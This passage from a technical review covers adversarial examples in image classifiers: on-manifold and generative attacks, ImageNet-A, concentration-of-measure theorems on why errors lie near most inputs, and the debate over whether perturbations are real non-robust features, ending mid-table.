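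Kindermans and Staats removed the doubt about labels by recomputing each curve's true label after every change. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves without repeating any, to approximate unlimited data, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. They then searched for damaging changes to the numbers that generate a curve, under nine limits on the size of the change. The most damaging limit reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes did less harm because they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to read. By contrast, a pixel attack of Euclidean length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

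Searching for adversarial examples inside the distribution raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25% to 5.2%, while searching in pixel space raised it about seventyfold, to 87%. The limits on perturbation size are on different scales in the two searches, but 5.2% was the highest error rate inside the distribution at any size tested.

The errors also differed in their distance from the true boundary. Kindermans and Staats estimated this distance as how much a curve's generating numbers had to change before it gained or lost a crossing. About 6% of test curves lay within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the curves the network misclassified. Errors from the on-manifold search were closer to the boundary than typical curves but further away than ordinary errors, and they tended to look ambiguous to people. Errors from the pixel attack occurred at all distances, and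 many were obvious mistakes.

On-manifold errors close to the true class boundary prove less than errors far from it, because a person might also miss that an image has barely crossed the boundary. Some of the on-manifold errors were far from the boundary, but these were rare in this well-trained network.

It also suggests why Madan and colleagues found so many more errors. Kindermans and Staats's network was 89.35% accurate when trained on only about 33,000 different curves. Madan and colleagues' half a million training images of 440 objects, each seen from random angles under random lights, may also be too few. The near-perfect networks for artificial points show that high accuracy alone does not guarantee robustness, even on the manifold.

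Training with random noise raised the ResNet-34's accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay close to the true boundary. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel and a typical length of 4.8, so it moved training images much farther than the attack could. The protection was weaker on larger images. At 120 × 120 pixels, a pixel attack with the same change per pixel as before left the noise-trained network at 88.52% accuracy, while the on-manifold search reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. Kindermans and Staats therefore do not expect noise training to work at every image size.

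### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether errors close to photographs are surprising, given how often networks misclassify noisy photographs. They distinguished between p, the distribution of the original photographs, and q, the distribution of photographs with random noise added.

For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. Only the part of the noise at a right angle to the decision boundary can push an image across it. This part has the same standard deviation σ as the noise in a single pixel value, however many pixels there are. If the classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the boundary is

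d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. A random change therefore has to be more than 20 times as long as a well-chosen one to cause an error even once in a hundred attempts.

Networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the relationship between the noise level and the distance was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. In two-dimensional slices through image space,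 the error found with noise and the error found by the attack lay in the same connected region.

A theorem extends part of this to every classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image (with μ below one half), then at least half of those copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A linear boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. A perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. For most noisy copies with σ = 0.1 to be that far from any error, the error rate in noise would have to be below about one in 10⁶⁷.

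The theorem is about noisy images, which lie off the natural distribution, so it does not directly apply to errors in p. The measurements undermine the idea of isolated pockets that only an attacker could reach, since random noise reaches the same region, only less efficiently. They also shift what needs explaining to the errors in noise, because once a network makes some of these, nearby adversarial examples follow almost automatically. The off-distribution view offers a possible explanation for the errors in noise.

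Noise training worked less well on photographs than on the curves. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The large number of curves, 66 million, may explain the difference. Another test by Ford and colleagues shows that small changes can cause many errors even without an attacker. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression that people can hardly notice.

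### Generative models as stand-ins for photographs

No renderer can draw every natural photograph, so searches for classifier failures among photographs depend on learned models of the images. Stutz and colleagues used learned models to make sensible changes to simple images, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. For photographs of faces, however, most of the supposedly on-manifold images did not look very realistic. They also found a weaker link between on-manifold robustness and test error for clothing than for rendered letters or handwritten characters, and they attribute this difference to the quality of the learned models.

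Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made the stronger claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. Their generative attack finds the code from which a generative model can approximately reproduce an image, then changes the code to generate a new image of the same class. The table compares its effect on test accuracy with that of the usual iterated pixel attack.

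| Training | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pixel | 3.92% | 5.39% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Generative | 10.74% | 3.41% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | Pixel | 95.51% | 50.18% | 38.88% |
| On pixel attacks | Generative | 15.53% | 8.51% | 7.23% |
| On generative attacks | Pixel | 2.11% | 3.21% | 0.03% |
| On generative attacks | Generative | 96.78% | 26.66% | 27.53% |

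Against networks with ordinary training, the generative attack is stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10. It is far stronger against networks trained on pixel attacks, but the two attacks' size limits are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack may change each value by 8/255, while the generative attack may change each number in the code by 0.1, and the resulting image can be far from the original. Xiao and colleagues chose the code limit based on the quality of the generated images. The safer conclusion is that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, because training on either one gives little or no protection against the other.

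They also compared two equally restricted attacks. For each class, they found the perpendicular directions in which the training images vary most and least, then confined each attack to 500 directions of one kind. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 12% with the high-variance directions and to 22% with the low-variance ones. A similar attack without the restriction reduced it to 5.27%.

This seems to contradict Shamir and colleagues, whose attacks along the approximated manifold had to be about six times as long as unrestricted ones. But they compared 128 directions along the manifold with the 2,944 others, whereas Xiao and colleagues compared equal numbers. The equal comparison again suggests that unrestricted attacks can be shorter because there are more directions off the manifold, not because classifiers are more sensitive in each of them.

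However, calling the high-variance directions "on-manifold" is an overstatement. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have about 24 dimensions. If so, a random step among 500 directions that include those 24 has less than 5% of its squared length along the manifold. Xiao and colleagues also report conflicting results for an adversarially trained network. They conclude that high-variance attacks are stronger, but their text gives a lower accuracy for the low-variance directions (58.74%) than for the high-variance ones (66.43%). They may have swapped the two numbers.

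Their theory for Gaussian data does not establish that the classifier mislabels an input, because its loss measures only how improbable the input is. The theory predicts that ordinary attacks concentrate on directions in which the data do not vary, where any change makes an input infinitely improbable. But an improbable input may still receive the right label, as the noisy digits from 2013 did.

#### Is a generated image already off the distribution?

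A generative model may leave faint traces in every image, so a network could fail on its images because they are slightly off-distribution. The search could also exploit the generative model's small imperfections to add an ordinary adversarial perturbation. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) found that the search does this with diffusion models. The usual method starts from random noise and lets the classifier's gradient push the image towards a wrong label at each denoising step. When they generated the same image with and without this push, the two versions hardly differed, so the search had made a new picture and added a standard adversarial perturbation to it.

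Collins and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural ones while the classifier pushes it towards the nearest region with the wrong label, and that the two balance just off the manifold. To prevent this, they average the classifier's response over altered copies of the image, such as rotated or cropped ones, because the effect of small perturbations rarely survives such changes. This was not enough by itself, so they also steer the image towards a combination of the true class and the wrong one. They report that the resulting images fool other networks much more often than images from earlier methods do, and that, as a set, they more closely resemble real photographs that networks misclassify.

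An image steered towards two classes may have features of both and no single correct label. Participants in Reznik's 2026 study sometimes disagreed about generated images too. A realistic appearance also doesn't establish that an image is natural. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as errors on images that occur naturally and look realistic to people. People can judge only the realism of a generated image, and an image of a frog altered by an ordinary adversarial attack also looks realistic.

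The objection is therefore reasonable for generative attacks on photographs. These include the ImageNet experiments of Madan and colleagues, who used a learned model to show photographs from slightly different angles and call the results only approximately in-distribution. The objection doesn't apply to the letters, scenes and curves, because the renderer that made them also made the training images.

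### Photographs that nobody altered

Real photographs avoid the objection. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that networks misclassify. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures. They kept an image only if each of two ResNet-50 networks misclassified it in all ten crops and gave its true class at most 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. The researchers then limited how often the same misclassification could occur, which left 1,452, and chose 80 clear ones by hand.

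To find failures among unaltered photographs, one can only collect a large pool and keep the images that a network misclassifies. An attacker can instead follow a gradient from one image to another that the network classifies slightly worse, but this alters the image. ImageNet-A, which was built by selection, therefore shows that networks misclassify clear natural images, but not that every photograph has such an image close to it.

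ImageNet-A was built from images that the ResNet-50s misclassify, so the informative results come from other networks. DenseNet-121 classified only about 2% of the images correctly, while ordinary networks usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimate that the graduate students who built the set classified about 90% of its images correctly. Different networks thus share many errors on natural images, as they do on images altered by an attack.

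Hendrycks and colleagues describe ImageNet-A as a substantial distribution shift. They measured the shift with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using a network's internal features. The FID was 50.40 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation images, compared with 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test images. This gap supports only the claim that the distribution shifted, because selecting images that a classifier gets wrong changes a collection's distribution by itself. The new image sources may also have increased the distance, and the FID cannot separate the two effects.

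Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, and ten times as much training data raised it by less than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the errors occur because classifiers rely on things that usually appear with an object, such as a hummingbird feeder with a hummingbird. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) supports this explanation for backgrounds. It reports that using object detection to reduce the influence of the background raised accuracy on ImageNet-A significantly.

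## Does high dimension make errors close to every input unavoidable?

In the searches over letters, rendered scenes and curves, more accurate networks generally had fewer errors inside the data distribution. Several theorems from 2018 suggest that accuracy may help less than this implies, because in a high-dimensional space even very rare errors can lie close to almost every input. An attacker can reach these errors without leaving the distribution. Whether this applies to photographs depends on how natural images are spread through image space.

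### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task whose distribution they knew exactly (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point in 500 dimensions. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 gives the right answer every time.

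They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with the usual step-by-step attack, but rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre after every step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so its true label and density never changed. From random points on the inner sphere, the attack reached an error after moving 0.18 on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A detector that looks for low density could not flag these errors, because density is the same everywhere on the sphere. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding errors after enough training, although some may have remained.

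A simpler network shows how such high accuracy is compatible with errors so close by. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and answers "inner sphere" if the sum is below 1. It is perfect only if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside this range.

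For example, suppose half the coefficients are 1.05 and the other half are 0.54, so that all 500 are wrong. On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1, and at a random point each half of the coordinates contributes almost equally to this total. The weighted sum is then close to 0.795, well below 1. An error requires the coordinates with coefficient 1.05 to contribute more than 90% of the total, which happens at fewer than one random point in 10³⁰. But an attacker can reach an error from a typical point by moving only 0.46, about a third of the distance between two random points.

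With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect solution, but ordinary training does not reliably preserve one. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps even though the average loss fell. This can happen because the average loss hardly depends on such rare points.

### Why rare errors can be close to everything

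The geometry is easier to calculate for a Gaussian distribution. Suppose each of 3,072 coordinates varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier errs whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The error region is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) and contains 1% of the probability. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it lies about 2.33 from the error region. Its length is about √3072 ≈ 55.4, so a shift of about 4% of its length (2.33/55.4) is enough to cause an error.

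The shifted point still looks like an ordinary sample, because its length grows by only about 0.05, while the lengths of random points typically vary by about 0.7. The arithmetic matches Ford and colleagues' formula for noisy photographs, but here the Gaussian is the data distribution itself, so the errors lie inside it.

It might seem that errors in some other shape, such as a compact ball, could stay further away from typical points. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. Its everyday relative is the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. A shape with a short boundary gains little when one adds a thin margin around it, and for a Gaussian the half-space gains least. As Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, state the inequality, if a region has probability Φ(a), the points within distance η of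 it have probability at least

Φ(a + η),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a region with a probability of 1%, a is −2.33. At least half of all points therefore lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% within 4.65, whatever the region's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: almost all the probability lies close to any region that contains a reasonable share of it.

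Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar result for the spheres. In n dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n. With 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, one of them with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and measured the error rate and the average distance to an error during training. The distance was always close to the theoretical limit. On this task, a network can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

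### What the theorems assume

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any concentrated distribution. If a classifier errs on a fixed share of inputs, such as 1%, then at least half of all inputs are close to an error, and applying concentration again extends this to nearly all inputs. For example, if the data have n independent coordinates, changing on the order of √n of them is enough to reach an error. With 10,000 coordinates, that is 100 of them, or 1%, up to a constant factor. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such errors in polynomial time. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated.

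Fawzi and colleagues assumed instead that a smooth generative model produces the images from d Gaussian numbers. Smooth here means that moving the numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class covers more than half the probability, the share of images whose predicted label changes within distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, the distance 2L is 20% of that length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000.

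Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images whose pixel values fill the range from 0 to 1, with a limit U on how densely a class can be packed anywhere. For evenly spread images, U is 1. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of image space, then the share of that class's images that it misclassifies, or that lie within Euclidean distance ε of a different label, is at least

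1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

with a misprinted exponent corrected. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.3%, although two random images with 3,072 values are typically 22.6 apart.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results that assume some ordinary test errors, like those for the spheres, from results that apply even to a classifier that makes no test errors. The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues and of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every classifier because they count any change in the classifier's label. A perfect classifier's label changes between two natural images only when the true label also changes, as when a handwritten 5 turns into a 6, so such a pair is not an adversarial example.

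If a classifier were perfect, the theorems would thus describe a property of the task itself, that most images of a frog lie a short distance from images of something else. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that either small changes can fool people too, or a smooth generative model with many dimensions describes natural images poorly. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence against inevitability, since people seem to be robust and make few errors.

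### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

Shafahi and colleagues' bound weakens quickly when a class occupies only part of image space. If each of the 3,072 values of a truck image could vary over only half its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 26, which is more than the distance between two random images. If natural images lay exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, U would be infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to give the manifold some volume, but U may still be very large.

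Packing each class into a small volume can also make robust classification possible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, summarise Pal, Sulam and Vidal's (2023) result that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A stronger condition that also keeps the classes apart guarantees that a robust classifier exists, whereas localisation alone does not, because two small regions can still touch.

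Madan and colleagues' artificial points show that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. A rule that classifies each point by whether its coordinates average above or below 15, midway between the two classes' ranges, withstands any change of less than 5 per coordinate, yet most of the trained networks were fragile. Robust classification is also possible on the spheres, where the quadratic network trained on unlimited data had no adversarial examples, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite the spheres as a case where even an optimal classifier has them.

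To test whether real image classes are localised, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most and least. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values in each image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical side of the box shrank from 45% of the pixel range to 5%. Photographs of food and computer-generated images gave similar results.

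The estimates are rough. The researchers needed at least 30,000 images per class, so they made altered copies of a much smaller number of originals. At 96 × 96, the images barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions, which makes the box look thinner than the class is. But this imprecision hardly matters, because for mean squared changes of 0.0001 per pixel value, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is informative only if λ is below about 0.0003, and the estimates are thousands of times larger.

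#### Measured distances and the theoretical limit

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with the robustness of networks of the time. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and attacked the images it produced, first allowing only changes that led to another image the model could generate, then allowing any change. The table gives the distance within which the label changed for a quarter of the images, as a share of the average image length.

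| Network | Error rate | Generated images only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The ordinary Wide ResNet changes its answer at a five-hundredth of the distance that the theorem allows, so geometry inside the distribution cannot be the whole reason its errors are so close. Most of the shortfall disappears when the attacker has to stay among generated images, which supports the view that the nearest errors lie off the distribution. The adversarially trained network's label changes ten times further away than the ordinary network's when the attacker can alter the image in any way, but only 1.4 times further away among generated images, which also supports this view.

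Fawzi and colleagues also proved that the two distances need not differ by more than a factor of two. Before classifying an input, a program can replace it with the nearest image that the generative model can produce. If an attacker has moved a generated image by δ, the replacement is at most δ from the attacked image and so at most 2δ from the original. The answer is correct if the classifier is right on all generated images within 2δ of the original. In practice, this requires a generative model that covers natural images well and a reliable search for the nearest generated image.

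They also prove that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share perturbations, with nearly the same limit on their size. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but the perturbations that transfer in practice are usually far smaller than the limit.

### Vulnerability at higher resolution

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to how hard robust classification is, because enlarging an image adds pixels without adding content. Shafahi and colleagues considered replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier's robustness, measured in Euclidean distance, then grows by a factor of b. The image's length grows by the same factor, so robustness relative to length stays the same. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues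 attributed to training. CIFAR-10 networks were also far more vulnerable than networks for 56 × 56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They took high-resolution photographs of seeds and food, along with computer-generated images that a network had to trace to one of ten image generators, and shrank them to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without three kinds of defence. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for the most robust network at each size into a typical change per value, in steps out of 255, and the total Euclidean length of the change.

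| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Total length, 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Computer-generated | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. It would have grown 6.25-fold if resolution made no difference, as for the best classifier of enlarged digits, because the change per value would have stayed the same. Under Shafahi and colleagues' bound with a fixed U, the total length would have stayed constant and the change per value would have fallen 6.25-fold. The networks therefore behave somewhat as the concentration theorems predict, even though the images violate the theorems' assumptions.

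This vulnerability is avoidable, though. A classifier for large images could average blocks of pixels and then apply a network trained on small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value as against the small-image network alone. However, the classifier would have only the small-image network's accuracy, which was typically lower.

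Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives limited support to the second possibility. It proves, without assuming any data distribution, that random, untrained networks have adversarial examples. Rotating the random weights of the first layer gives an equally likely network, so the proof can apply isoperimetry to the rotations instead of to the data. However, the bound is small only when the input has many values at each position, so it is not small for colour photographs, which have three.

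### How low would the error rate have to be?

Under the theorems that start from test errors, errors can lie further away as the error rate falls, and at a rate of zero there are none. But the distance grows very slowly. The table gives the largest possible distance from a typical point to the nearest error, for Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions.

| Error rate | Largest distance | Share of typical length |
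|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.58 | 4.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 7.03 | 12.7% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 21.3 | 38% |

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training misclassifies about one test image in 200. Doubling the largest possible distance would require an error rate of about one in eight million. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to confirm such a rate.

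For real images, the error rate is also a poor predictor of robustness. The most robust model in the same comparison misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, nearly 13 times as many as the most accurate one. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar mismatch on MNIST. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to an error of 1.3, while an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4% had an estimated average distance of 5.0. They also constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but lies 6.59 away on average, so a 1% error rate does not by itself imply a smaller average distance on MNIST. The ordinary network's errors are much closer than its error rate requires, and adversarial training removed many of the nearest ones without making the network more accurate.

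## Are the perturbations real features of the data?

Geometry alone does not explain why a network's nearest errors lie in particular directions, or why separately trained networks share so many of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the pattern an attack adds to an image is often a real clue to the wrong class, one that also occurs in natural images but that people can't see. The network errs because it relies on this clue, which works well on natural images. An attacked image of a frog would then combine a visible frog with the faint pattern of a truck. Natural images may never combine the two, so the attacked image can lie off the data distribution even though each part is common in natural data.

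### Useful features that are easy to flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every input:

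average of [min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is a useful, non-robust feature.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. After scaling, the second measurement is more useful, with a correlation with the class of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the first. If an attacker can change either measurement by 0.2, the first measurement's correlation falls only to 0.57, but the second's falls to −0.89.

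The most accurate classifier gives these measurements weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker can move the average member of a class to the boundary with a change of 0.125. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time, and the attacker needs a change of 1 to reach its boundary. More data would not make the accurate classifier more robust, because its weights are already the most accurate ones for the distribution.

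Ilyas and colleagues analysed adversarial training for Gaussian data of this kind. For small attacks, it in effect replaces each variance v with

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

where c depends on the size of the attack. With c = 0.1, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.85. The change needed to reach the boundary rises to 0.77, and accuracy falls to 86%. Here robustness costs accuracy because the classifier has to neglect a good clue. Ilyas and colleagues also describe similar data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, although ordinary training does not find it.

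### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real perturbations contain such clues, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations pointed to the given labels:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and attacked the image so that the network would assign it to that class. The change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 2 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly.
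3. They labelled the attacked image with the target class, which looks like a mistake to people.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every deer "dog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet's animal photographs into nine groups. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

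| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more striking result, because the visible content of the training images was misleading. A network that had learned from this content would classify an unaltered deer as a dog. When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way, so that "dog" counted as the right answer for a deer, the network scored only 16.2%.

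The pattern reversed in a control experiment, where Ilyas and colleagues made the images by attacking an adversarially trained network. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Those perturbations evidently contained too little information about the target class to outweigh the visible content.

### What success on clean images proves

The test images contain no perturbations, so whatever the new network uses to recognise a dog must be present in natural photographs of dogs. In the next-class version, the perturbations were the only part of the training images whose link to the label "dog" also holds in natural images. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that predict the class in natural data.

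The experiment would fail on the linear classifier with 999 unused inputs. An attack on that classifier mostly changes inputs that are zero in all natural data. A new classifier trained on the relabelled adversarial examples would learn to use those inputs, which are zero in the test data. It would also learn the one informative input with the wrong sign, so it would misclassify every test example. Because the experiment succeeded with real networks, leftover weights cannot be the whole explanation for attacks on them. Even if the features involved lie perpendicular to the image manifold, as in the dimpled manifold model, natural images must vary at least slightly in those directions for the features to help classify them.

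The experiment is more informative than the formal definition. Under that definition, the score of the linear classifier with unused inputs is a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label perfectly until someone attacks it. Nakkiran (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that every distribution has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures of a robust feature and a useless one, but point out that networks trained on them would have done poorly on the clean test set.

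The result does not show that the attacked images lie inside the data distribution, or that every perturbation consists of features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues say in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They were replying in the online journal *Distill*, where several researchers had tested the original claims.

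#### Faint traces of visible features

Goh (2019), one of those researchers, asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on clean test images, so such traces explain part of the 63.3%. They may explain a larger part, since a nonlinear classifier could extract more from robust features. With the next class as the target, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

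Engstrom and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the target. With random targets, half the images labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9, for an average of 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. These averages have the correct signs, so a classifier can learn from the small difference between them. If instead every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog", the images labelled "cat" are all at −0.9, and the feature has the wrong sign. The 43.7% is therefore much stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

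In the same exchange, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the attacked one through its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. If it copies the features instead, those features must work on natural images, or the new network would fail when tested on them. This answer convincingly supports the claim that useful features exist, but the experiment reveals only features that the attacked network had already learned.

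### Training data without non-robust features

If fragile networks learn their fragility from the data, removing the non-robust features should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them using an adversarially trained network. For each CIFAR-10 image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations in that network's last hidden layer as the original did. They gave the new image the original's label, then trained an ordinary network on the new images. As a control, they made a "non-robust" dataset in the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one.

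| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, length 0.25 | Attacked, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data gives an ordinarily trained network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does. The information about which features are robust still comes from an adversarially trained network.

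Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack and found even less robustness. Their best network classified 18.93% of images correctly under perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. A network trained on a robust dataset scored 12.37% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. They concluded that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. These results weaken the claim that filtering the data is enough to make a network robust, but they do not affect the relabelling experiment, which concerns usefulness rather than robustness.

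### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that predict the label in natural images. His attack pushes the image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct answer:

min over x′ of L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

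where f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the target and y the true label. If the perturbation contained a clue that all the networks use, the ten others would respond to it too, so the search avoids such clues.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The table compares his attack with the usual iterative attack on CIFAR-10.

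| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Gives a new network the same wrong answer | Relabelled training: correct labels | Relabelled training: shifted labels |
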